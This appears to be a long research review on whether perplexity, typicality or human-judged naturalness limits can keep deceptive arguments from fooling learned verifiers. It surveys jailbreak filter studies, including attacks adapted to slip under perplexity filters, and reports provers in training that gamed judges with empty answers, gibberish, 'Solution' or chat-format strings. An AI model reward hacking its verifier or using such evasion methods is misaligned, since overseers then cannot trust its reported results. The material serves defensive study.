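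### Text that is too predictable

All of these caps exclude only text that is too surprising. Text can also be too predictable, since the most probable text is often one that nobody would write. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the single most likely sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so in practice the result is roughly 60 heads, and a report of 100 heads would arouse suspicion.

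Information theorists call the sequences that one should expect the *typical set*. Let H be the *entropy rate* of a source, which is the surprisal per token that it produces on average in the long run. A sequence of N tokens is typical if its own average is within a small margin ε of H:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\ln p(w_1 \dots w_N) - H \right| < \varepsilon.$$

For the coin, H is 0.673 nats per flip. A sequence with exactly 60 heads matches this, while 100 heads average only 0.511 nats and fall outside the typical set for any small ε. For sources that are regular enough, the typical set contains nearly all the probability once the sequences are long. A limit based on typicality bounds perplexity from below as well as from above. An argument that repeats "so the answer is 100" forty times would pass any perplexity cap, because a language model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly, but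 it would fall below the lower bound.

Generative models of images show the same effect. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) describe a model trained on pictures of clothing that gave an all-black image the highest likelihood of any input tested, although nobody saw the model generate one. They propose a test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is too far above or below the usual value.

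Some evidence for text comes from human ratings. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had language models write stories and news summaries using several methods of choosing the next word, from always taking the most likely word to sampling at random. Five people rated each text. Texts whose total surprisal lay within one standard deviation of the model's entropy got significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range, and the worst-rated texts tended to be much too predictable. Meister and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It also covers only stories and summaries, and a worked sum is presumably more predictable than a story, so the floor for arguments would have to come from honest arguments of the same kind.

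Typicality can fail in the same way as whole-text perplexity, because it also relies on an average. Sixty heads followed by forty tails is a typical sequence, since it has the same probability as any other sequence with 60 heads. Likewise, if honest solutions average 3.6 nats per token, the argument with the garbled string is typical. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) construct a similar case in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, in which a sequence repeats its first two values for ever and still has the right average. They add that the mathematical guarantee behind the typical set holds only for special kinds of distribution, which may not include real text.

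A stricter version checks each token. *Locally Typical Sampling* proposes generating text by choosing tokens whose surprisal is close to the model's expected surprisal at that point, and a filter could make the same comparison. A surprisal of 9 nats is unremarkable where a story introduces a new character's name, since many names would do, but very odd in the middle of a stock phrase. This version would catch the garbled string if the reference model predicted ordinary prose there. It still tests one text at a time, unlike a limit on how far a prover's whole distribution of texts may differ from an honest writer's.

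### Scoring an argument alone or given the question

Any score based on a language model also depends on what the model reads first. It can score an argument z alone, or it can read the question x and then score z:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(z_i \mid z_1 \dots z_{i-1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(z_i \mid x, z_1 \dots z_{i-1}).$$

Jailbreak filters usually do the first because the prompt is the first thing the attacker writes. Meister and colleagues did the second in their rating study, estimating a separate entropy for each story prompt and news article.

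A solution's perplexity alone can differ a lot from its perplexity given the question. A solution to Tom and Jerry's paint problem repeats the sizes of the rooms, which are hard to predict without the question and easy to predict with it. Suppose that a solution has 60 tokens, of which 10 are copied numbers. Each copied number has a surprisal of 6 nats alone and 0.5 nats given the question, and every other token has a surprisal of 2 nats either way. The perplexity is then about 14 alone and about 6 given the question. A well-written solution to some other problem looks natural alone but has a higher perplexity given the question, so the mismatch can be detected only when the question is included.

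Scoring given the question therefore seems the better choice for arguments, but it has two drawbacks. First, if the question contains an odd string, repeating that string in the argument becomes predictable, which matters if the prover can influence the question. Second, and more basically, a capable reference model that is given the paint problem may assign nearly all its probability to the correct quotient, 2.875, making the wrong value 3.25 the most surprising token in the solution. A strict enough limit would then exclude the solution because it is wrong. The verifier would look sound against the remaining threat set, but partly because the reference model had already been used to filter out wrong answers. Assessing the verifier would therefore require reporting how many wrong arguments the limit had removed.

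### Asking people

One can also ask people whether a text looks natural. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that swap words in a review to fool a classifier. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call an altered text *valid* if readers still give it the original's label, such as "positive" for a positive review, and *natural* if readers think a person wrote it. "Valid" here has nothing to do with valid reasoning. They measure naturalness mainly by *suspicion*, the share of texts that readers mark as altered by a computer.

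The team recruited 378 adults and showed each five altered and five untouched reviews, one at a time and in random order. The altered reviews came from nine attacks. Readers suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the untouched ones. They correctly labeled 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the untouched ones.

Higher validity did not always come with less suspicion. Readers correctly labelled 86.8% of the texts from an attack called Kuleshov, yet suspected 63.9% of them. With another attack, BAE, they suspected 50.6% of the texts but correctly labelled only 55.4%, which is close to guessing between positive and negative. BAE often changed what a review meant without making it look much stranger. An argument written from scratch has no direct counterpart to this kind of validity, so a limit judged by humans has to rest on naturalness.

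Suspicion was closely linked to clarity, with readers suspecting 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Dyrmishi and colleagues report no such link with grammatical errors. That result is harder to interpret because the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, while the results table lists answers by whether it had errors, so it is unclear which question a "yes" answers.

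Yes-or-no answers also don't show how sure people are. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) used a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The study collected 3,715 ratings of sentences from film reviews, some untouched and others altered by four attacks. Untouched sentences averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, so on average even the altered sentences fell on the human side of the scale. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43.

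These ratings depend heavily on the cut-off. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, readers suspected 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the untouched ones. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. The gap is 10 percentage points either way, but the first rule would admit most altered sentences and the second would exclude most genuine ones. Raters' expectations also affect the scores. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group of raters that most of the sentences were altered, the average score over all sentences rose from 2.35 to 2.60, although the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

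Automatic measures of overlap between an altered sentence and its original were almost unrelated to suspicion. The team also trained models to predict the suspicion ratings, and the best one reached a correlation of 0.515 with human scores. That was good enough to help an attacker, because when the team made one attack keep the predicted suspicion low, raters found the new version more human-looking than the old one in 18 of 23 pairs. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, similarly removed especially odd results by putting limits on changed names, inconsistent word endings and non-English words.

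These studies differ from the case of a prover in two ways. The texts were short, at most 50 words in the larger study, and the readers were looking for tampering in human writing. An honest prover may be a language model, in which case "a person wrote this" is the wrong standard. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* has a more suitable comparison. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks read a model's replies and marked those they thought had been manipulated to impress a model acting as judge. They caught at least 95% of the replies from attacks that insert stock phrases, and about half of those that were only padded. Another attack uses a preamble to steer the model's whole reply. The annotators marked 14% of these replies, compared with 12% of the untouched ones, so a limit based on their judgment would keep most of these replies in the threat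 set.

For each measure, the table lists the odd or manipulated text it admits to the threat set and the ordinary text it wrongly excludes.

| Measure | Odd or manipulated text it admits | Ordinary text it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | A short garbled stretch in a long argument; endless repetition | Very short texts; arguments made up mostly of code or formulas |
| Windowed perplexity | A single odd token; endless repetition | Arguments with one web address, formula or run of rare names |
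| Word-pair perplexity | Nonsense in which each word fits the one before | Text in languages that are rare in the counts, such as Finnish |
| Typicality of the whole text | Very odd and very predictable stretches that average out | Unusually plain or formulaic arguments |
| Perplexity given the question | Odd strings that the question already contains | Correct solutions by an unexpected method |
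| Human suspicion | Replies that a model wrote under a preamble tuned to impress a judge | About a fifth of untouched reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues |

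## What happened when perplexity filters were tried against jailbreak prompts?

Most of the practical experience with perplexity limits comes from jailbreaks. The attacker starts from a request x that a chat model M should refuse, such as a request for malware, and turns it into a prompt x′ with the same intent. Researchers usually have a judge J, often another language model, read the reply and decide whether it gives the attacker what they wanted. The attack succeeds if

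$$J(M(x'),\, x) = 1,$$

and its *success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which this happens.

This condition doesn't require x′ to make sense. People found the early jailbreaks by trial and error and wrote them in ordinary language, for example as role-play. In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the search with a program called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It adds a string of about 20 tokens to the request and keeps swapping tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG selects tokens only for this effect, and readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so the search nearly always ends in gibberish made of bits of words, stray punctuation and scraps of code.

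### Filters against gibberish

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to make 1,407 attack prompts and computed their perplexity under GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A few scored below 18 because they still ended in GCG's starting string, a very predictable row of exclamation marks that did not work as an attack. Every prompt that might have worked scored above 200.

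Perplexity alone did not reliably separate attacks from ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas gathered about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Those in proper English mostly had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, such as a word or two from the middle of a conversation. Others contained foreign words, formulas, code or misspellings. Attacks made up less than 1% of all the prompts, so a filter that flagged only 1% of the ordinary ones would have raised about 1,750 false alarms, more than the number of attacks.

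Taking length into account solved most of this problem. GCG prompts are fairly long, because each contains a complete request plus the added string, while the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On prompts held back from training, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks. Judging by the accuracy scores they report, it wrongly flagged only one or two of some 26,000 ordinary prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test, whose perplexity was in the same range as that of ordinary text.

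Jain and colleagues tested GCG against filters on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters, using each model's own probabilities to compute perplexity. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to the most vulnerable model and 4% to the least vulnerable. At most 1% of the attack prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed filter. However, the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9% on average and 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

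They also tried an *adaptive attack*, meaning one built with knowledge of the defence. The modified GCG scored each candidate string on both how well it made the model comply and how low its perplexity was. As they put more weight on perplexity, the attack soon did worse than the plain harmful request with no string added. At the highest weight where the attack was still useful, nearly all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Strings of 10 tokens had an average success rate of 52%, compared with 32% for strings of 20, but the windowed filter still stopped two thirds of the shorter strings.

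Jain and colleagues were surprised that the filter held up, because attackers had defeated such detectors for images. An attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction helps, and an image usually has enough pixels to fool the classifier and the detector together. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, because an attacker can only replace one token with another, and most replacements make the text worse. Jain and colleagues estimated that a GCG attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier. They inferred that the filter held up because the available methods of optimising text were weak, and cautioned that this "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

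### Attackers who planned for the filter

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, had attackers try to get a model to write the word "purple", a harmless goal that made success unambiguous. They trained three chat models to avoid the word and added a filter based on perplexity and length, like that of Alon and Kamfonas. With both defences, neither ordinary questions nor GCG strings got any of the models to write it. But when the attacker took the filter into account, the defences stopped none of the attacks on one model, 6.7% on another and 24.2% on the third. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the comparison.

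These prompts still contained an optimised string, diluted with simple prose. Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity and length could stop them. Their conclusion is convincing for perplexity measured over the whole prompt, but a filter that measured it over shorter windows could still have caught them. A filter that also rejected very low perplexity would have caught many prompts this predictable, at least until the attacker used less padding. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that repetition can also lower perplexity enough for a filter to miss text it would otherwise flag.

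Boreiko and colleagues put filters to a harder test by applying their word-pair limit to every 8-token window, which rules out dilution. They ran five attacks on ten chat models, using 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks, GCG and a random search called PRS, look for strings without regard to fluency, and the limit stopped nearly everything their original versions produced. The team then adapted all five attacks to discard, during the search, any candidate text that broke the limit. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

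| Attack | How it produces text | Original attack, no limit | Adapted attack, under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a string, inside a hand-written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Search for a string, guided by the model's gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Repeated variation and paraphrase of written prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
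| BEAST | Adds likely next tokens, keeping the most effective | 10% | 10% |

The perplexity limit lowered PRS's success rate by only 7 percentage points on average. The drop on individual models ranged from zero to 19 points, with the largest on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Even under the limit, PRS succeeded about six times as often as PAIR, whose prompts are fluent by design. Errors by the judge cannot explain a gap this large, since it agreed with Boreiko and colleagues on 92% of the 2,000 replies they labelled by hand.

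The limit changed the strings that PRS produced. On Llama 2, the adapted attack used word pairs that were more common than those in the original attack, and it rarely used pairs missing from the reference text. The attack on Llama 3.1 changed less because the original version already used fairly common pairs. The limit still did not require the strings to make sense as a whole.

### Why the two studies disagree

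Jain and colleagues found that attackers could hardly keep perplexity low and still succeed, whereas Boreiko and colleagues found that the best attack did both most of the time. One reason for the difference is the choice of attack. Jain and colleagues adapted GCG, which averaged only 28% success in the later study even without a perplexity limit. Boreiko and colleagues also criticise the earlier experiments for reporting low success rates even on models with little safety training, which they say created a false sense of security. The stronger attack in the later study worked on models with more safety training.

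How the attack was adapted probably mattered too. Jain and colleagues' version of GCG kept sacrificing success for lower perplexity, even when a string was already natural enough to pass. PRS treated the limit as pass or fail, so once a string was under the threshold, the search could focus on making the model comply. Boreiko and colleagues' first adaptations of PRS were weaker, and they settled on the final version after talking to the people who had invented the attack. If they had stopped earlier, the limit would have looked more effective than it was.

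The type of perplexity does not explain the difference. Boreiko and colleagues also ran PRS against a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own probabilities, as Jain and colleagues had done. On 50 requests, the success rate fell from 90% without a filter to 62%, the same as under the word-pair limit. But the median attack took almost seven times as much computation as without a filter, compared with one and a half times for the word-pair limit. This extra computation can make a neural filter seem stronger than it is, though the filter might satisfy a defender whose attackers have little computation available.

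The filters also differed in strictness. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions, whereas Boreiko and colleagues chose a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes. When they tightened it so that only 95% passes, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. At comparable strictness, the two studies' results are therefore closer than their headline numbers. However, the stricter test covered only 50 requests and one model, which was among the most resistant to PRS. When Boreiko and colleagues tried prompts made at different levels of strictness on other models, including OpenAI's GPT models, success rates stayed high at every level for most of those models.

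A lenient perplexity limit barely hinders a good attack, and a strict one may hinder it on some models but also rejects many ordinary prompts. Neither limit makes the attacks that pass it read naturally. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) found that some low-perplexity attack text is still easy to detect by asking a language model to rate its readability.

### Fluent jailbreaks and newer models

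The 23 handwritten prompts that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed were a small sample, but later results were similar. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and tested them on six downloadable models, among them Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. They scored the prompts with a detector that used 10-token windows, at five thresholds. Each combination of prompt, model and threshold gave one record, for a total of 3,000. The detector flagged none of them, although the jailbreak succeeded in 346.

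The filter flagged none of these prompts, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. This result needs some caution because the detector was a variant based on token ratios, and the collection contained no optimised strings that would have shown whether it could flag anything at these settings. The models' own training mattered far more than the filter. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts even with no defence, while IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56 and Microsoft's Phi-4 with 24.

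*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) compares perplexity filters with content-based filters on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. A perplexity filter based on GPT-2 did not change the success rates of fluent attacks, which stayed at 57% for PAIR, 76% for the related attack TAP, and 45% for a later version of AutoDAN. When Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text, screened the prompts instead, the rates fell to 32%, 33% and 10%. Another filter, which checked the model's replies, lowered all three rates to between 1% and 4%.

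PAIR's 57% here is far above its 13% average in Boreiko and colleagues' tests. Those tests used different models and harmful requests, and every model had a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) that stressed safety. Boreiko and colleagues' finding that optimised strings beat fluent prompts is therefore good evidence about those ten models in that set-up, but not a general rule. Some newer models may resist optimised strings better and fluent prompts worse, or the reverse.

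### From jailbreaks to arguments

The early filter results measured how well perplexity caught the output of one search program, and they changed when people searched in other ways. Results for a verifier can change in the same way. If all the wrong arguments known to fool it have high perplexity, this may be true of every wrong argument that would fool it, or it may only mean that nobody has yet trained a prover to stay below the limit. Given the experience with PRS, one failed attempt to train such a prover would not settle which explanation is right.

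Anyone who claims that a perplexity limit keeps attacks out should also report the share of honest text it rejects. On Llama 2, changing only the threshold cut the success rate of PRS from just over 60% to about 25% at most. Alon and Kamfonas avoided most false alarms by considering length as well as perplexity, but this is unlikely to work for arguments. The ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity in their data were short, whereas a proof full of formulas is long and also has high perplexity.

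The larger difference is that a jailbreak attacker wants a forbidden output, while a deceptive prover wants the verifier to believe a false claim. The jailbreak attacker does not have to persuade the model of anything, so gibberish is as good as prose if it works. Gibberish would hardly persuade a human verifier. A learned verifier might accept it, but a deceptive prover has no special reason to write it.

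The conflict that Jain and colleagues found between fluency and success may not arise for a deceptive prover. GCG starts from strings that work because of their effect on the network, and making them fluent weakens that effect. A deceptive prover can start from a fluent, correct solution and change one number, as in the paint problem. The modest success of some fluent jailbreaks also gives little reason to expect fluent false arguments to fail. Developers train chat models specifically to refuse harmful requests in plain language, and PAIR's prompts have to overcome that training. A verifier may have had no comparable training on the particular mistake it needs to catch.

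A defender can also look for the forbidden output itself. In the "purple" experiment, the operator could search each reply for the word and withhold those that contain it. Kim and colleagues make the same point with a benchmark that counted between 32% and 92% of five models' replies as toxic. Withholding every reply flagged by the benchmark's own toxicity detector necessarily brought this to zero, since the same detector defined what counted as toxic. Real definitions of harm are less exact, but a filter can still use them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten kinds of jailbreak and report that nearly every kind could be detected by at least one content filter, although individual filters sometimes missed a kind entirely.

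Nothing similar is available for arguments. When a deceptive argument succeeds, the verifier outputs "accept", as it does for a good argument. The subject doesn't help either, because a wrong solution about paint has the same subject as a right one. That leaves checking whether the argument is wrong, which was already the verifier's job. Researchers can avoid this difficulty in experiments by using problems with known answers, but someone who needs a verifier for a new problem doesn't have the answer.

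Documents that a model reads as evidence before answering are a closer comparison to the arguments a verifier reads, because both influence the reader through their content. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tests whether perplexity under Llama 2 can separate adversarial documents from genuine ones. On a collection of general-knowledge questions, the genuine documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 but varied widely, and the adversarial ones clustered around 12.2, well inside the normal range. The detector scored 0.548 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.760 on questions that require combining several documents, but any useful threshold would still have flagged many genuine documents. On financial text, the adversarial documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed all of them. A filter for low perplexity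 would have removed the most reliable genuine passages.

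## Are the texts that fool learned verifiers gibberish or ordinary language?

Both gibberish and ordinary language fool learned verifiers, and the mix varies greatly between verifiers. The evidence covers *reward models*, which give a text a numerical score that developers use to train another model, and *model judges*, which are language models that read an argument and accept or reject it. In most of these studies, the judge also receives a *reference answer*, known to be correct, so it only has to check whether two answers agree. Researchers measure failures by the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong arguments that the verifier accepts.

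### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on a public test of reward models. They trained a language model to get high scores from it, but scrambled the language model's vocabulary so that everything it wrote reached the reward model as nonsense.

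The team then used the attack to generate eight texts for each of 100 prompts. The nonsense averaged +43.78, while answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged +17.48, and every one of the 800 texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's text, which repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" between scraps of several languages, scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story.

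These scores alone don't show whether the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar or fails only on particular strings. To find out, Zhang and colleagues also scored sequences of random tokens, which averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5. Scrambled text from before the training scored even lower, at −18.15. The reward model therefore gives ordinary gibberish low scores, and its failures are rare strings that the search found. A developer who tested it on a few thousand random strings would have missed them.

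Scores also depended on length. In a second version of the attack, which used a different scrambling, the full texts of 2,048 tokens averaged +33.64, but the same texts cut to 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7, well below GPT-5's score. A test on shorter extracts would have missed this failure as well. Both versions also worked on a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3, averaging +14.81 and +16.86 against +8.12 for GPT-5.

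Zhang and colleagues did not test a perplexity filter or any other defence. A human reader would reject these texts at a glance, but a cap on whole-text perplexity might let them through because repetition lowers their perplexity. Windowed perplexity should do better, since each odd string is surprising the first time it appears. A fixed table of word-pair counts should do better still, because repetition doesn't change the counts. I suspect a windowed limit would exclude nearly all of these texts. But that would be little evidence of what the same attack would find if it were trained to stay below the limit, which is how jailbreaks got past such limits.

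### Answers with almost nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the failure they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by accident. They were training a model on reasoning problems, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the judge, when the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was instead writing openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that "Thought Process:" eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

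The team then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of judges. Some were openings like these, and others were a full stop, a comma, a colon or a blank space. Across five question sets, Meta's Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. The leading commercial models of the time did better: GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. In the worst case, Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space as the answer to 95.1% of problems from a US mathematics competition.

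Oddly, a judge may accept "Solution" as a response even when it has been given the correct answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, the false acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths. Perhaps a judge that is given the question solves it and then compares its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. This cannot fully explain the errors, since removing the question only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of open-ended questions.

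Many honest solutions begin with "Solution", so the word is strange as an answer only because the text stops there. Perplexity as usually computed misses this because it scores the tokens in the text but not the ending. Suppose that "Solution" has a surprisal of 2 nats and that the reference model gives a one-in-a-million chance, or 13.8 nats, to the text ending straight after it. The perplexity is about 7 without the ending and about 2,700 with the ending counted as a token. A perplexity limit would therefore keep most near-empty answers in the threat set unless it counted the ending. A limit based on human judgment would exclude them, as would a rule that an argument has to state an answer.

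These failures were also easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 examples of graded answers, added 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers, and trained a new judge on the combined data. The new judge wrongly accepted the ten near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them was in the added data. It still agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw a similar collapse with a small verifier they had trained to compare maths answers. The training had made the verifier more accurate on a fixed test. But when they used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model, the rewards jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers worsened. The model was now writing either a single character such as "{" or long runs of meaningless text.

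This result counts against one of the main arguments for a naturalness limit, that a prover which starts as a language model will not write gibberish. The prover learned to write gibberish on its own because the verifier rewarded it. Huang and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the training objective kept the prover close to its starting point. A penalty might have prevented the gibberish, but they did not run that comparison.

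They also tried 13 types of ready-made attack on a range of verifiers, using 471 problems, and readable text fooled the verifiers more often than gibberish did. Across the 16 verifiers with reported results for both, gibberish succeeded 5% of the time on average, against 22% for a readable type of attack that they call "answer explanation". The explanations worked better on 13 of the 16. The gap was largest for a small Qwen model specialised in maths, which gibberish fooled 5.5% of the time and explanations 77.9%. However, nobody had optimised this gibberish against the verifiers, so it resembles the random tokens in Zhang and colleagues' control more than their attack. The comparison therefore shows which text works better without a search, but not which would work better if an attacker searched equally hard for both.

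In the main results, no attack type fooled either version of a verifier called xVerify more than 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used the larger version for training, its rewards stayed in line with GPT-4o's assessments throughout. They think it helps that xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the other verifiers first write out reasoning, which an attack can steer. That can only be part of the explanation, because attacks in the next study fooled judges that also answer with just yes or no.

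### Text that a prover might write by itself

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) studied how a judge handles text that a *policy* (a model in training) might naturally write, rather than strange strings optimised by outside attackers. They therefore took strings of up to seven tokens that language models rate as likely after a maths question, and kept those that turned a judge's "no" into a "yes".

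For each question, the most natural string in their collection had a perplexity between 1 and 100, given the question. For strings from GCG, the jailbreak search program, the same figure was between a million and a hundred million. Many of the strings that fooled Google's Gemma are common ways to open a solution, such as "Note:", "Given that" or "We are given". Many of those that fooled Llama models are pieces of chat format rather than language, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, sometimes followed by "YES". Such markers can be quite predictable to a language model, so a string can have low perplexity without being ordinary language.

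In the first test, the string replaced the whole answer. The team tested six general-purpose judges on four collections of problems, and the false acceptance rate was over 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations. In the other two, it was 69% and 79%.

Those rates count a problem as a failure if any string in the collection fools the judge on it, and some collections were large. For Llama 3.3 70B on one set of maths problems, the best single string worked on 32.7% of problems, the best 70 together on 71.0%, and all 936 on 99.85%. The median string worked 30.3% of the time across all judges and problems, but some did far better. For example, Qwen3-30B accepted the single word "Okay," (including the comma) as the answer to between 50% and 87% of problems, depending on the problem set.

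The perplexity figures have a similar limitation. They describe the most natural string available for each question, whether or not it fools the judge on that question, while the success rates count any string, however unnatural. Nobody has reported how often judges fail after every string with a perplexity above 100 is discarded, so we don't know how many failures such a limit would leave. The result for "Okay," suggests that it would leave many for Qwen3-30B.

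The second test appended the string to a wrong answer. This is closer to what a deceptive prover would do, and the rates were much lower. The table gives averages over the four collections of problems. The last two judges are specialised, and Master-RM is the judge that Zhao and colleagues repaired.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (built on Llama 3) | 86.3% | 58.1% |
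| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 6.2% | 0% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0% |

Part of the drop may come from the smaller collections of strings used for most of the general-purpose judges in the second test, but most of it is probably real. A judge can compare a wrong number with the reference answer, but "Okay," contains no answer to compare. The wrong answers were also very short, usually one sentence that gave the answer to some other problem. The study does not test a full derivation with one mistake in it, like the paint solution.

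### Which of these texts a prover reaches

There are good reasons to limit the threat set to texts that a policy can produce. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted anything that contained the word "python", the trained model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted anything that opened with "Certainly", the model got stuck at 64.3%. A fault that fired only half the time did no such harm, because the model never learned to use it. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger word before training, multiplied by how much extra reward the word brought, so a fault that the model never triggers has no effect on training.

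Perplexity is only a rough guide to what a prover will stumble on. By the definition of perplexity, the probability that a model writes a particular text z of N tokens in reply to x is

$$P(z \mid x) = \mathrm{PPL}(z \mid x)^{-N}.$$

A single token with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of 1 in 100. In a training run of 8,000 outputs, the length Li and colleagues used, about 80 outputs would start with that token. A string of seven tokens with the same perplexity has a probability of 1 in 10^14 and would almost certainly never occur. Both would pass a perplexity limit of 100. Many different strings may have the same effect on the judge, and their probabilities add up, so this calculation understates the danger from any one kind of text. But it explains why the failures seen in training tend to be short.

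Li and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to judge a very small model, with half a billion parameters, as it was trained to solve maths problems. They did not show the small model any of their strings. In five of ten runs, Qwen3-30B accepted at least 200 wrong answers, which they count as a collapse. The same happened in three of ten runs on an easier set of problems. Over all 20 runs, 88% of the falsely accepted answers were empty. A few hundred contained chat-format text like the text the search had found, such as "You are a helpful assistant". In one run the small model produced gibberish for a while, repeating "AuthProvider" dozens of times, before its answers became empty.

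The most common failure in these runs was the empty answer, which the standard definition of perplexity doesn't cover. With N = 0 the formula divides by zero, so a perplexity limit doesn't determine whether an empty text is natural. A filter that looks for a window above the threshold finds none and lets the text through. The fix is trivial but has to be added explicitly.

In other runs, the results depended on the pairing of prover and verifier. Three runs with a seven-billion-parameter model in place of the tiny one produced 96, 164 and 191 false acceptances, so the stronger prover relied less on the judge's weakness but still used it. When the tiny model was paired with Omni-Judge, it never wrote the chat-format strings that fool Omni-Judge, and training did not collapse. Those strings could safely have been left out of the threat set for that prover, though a prover built on Llama might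 well produce them.

Li and colleagues' strings fooled a judge called general-verifier on less than 4% of problems in every collection, so it looked like the safest of the ten judges they tested. But when they used it for training, all five runs collapsed, and about half of all outputs were false acceptances. The prover had learned to submit solutions that broke off before giving an answer, and the judge filled in an answer in its own reasoning and approved it. This fits the idea that judges accept "Solution" because they solve the problem themselves. The threat set was supposed to represent what a prover might write, but its strings came from other models, and the prover in training wrote something different.

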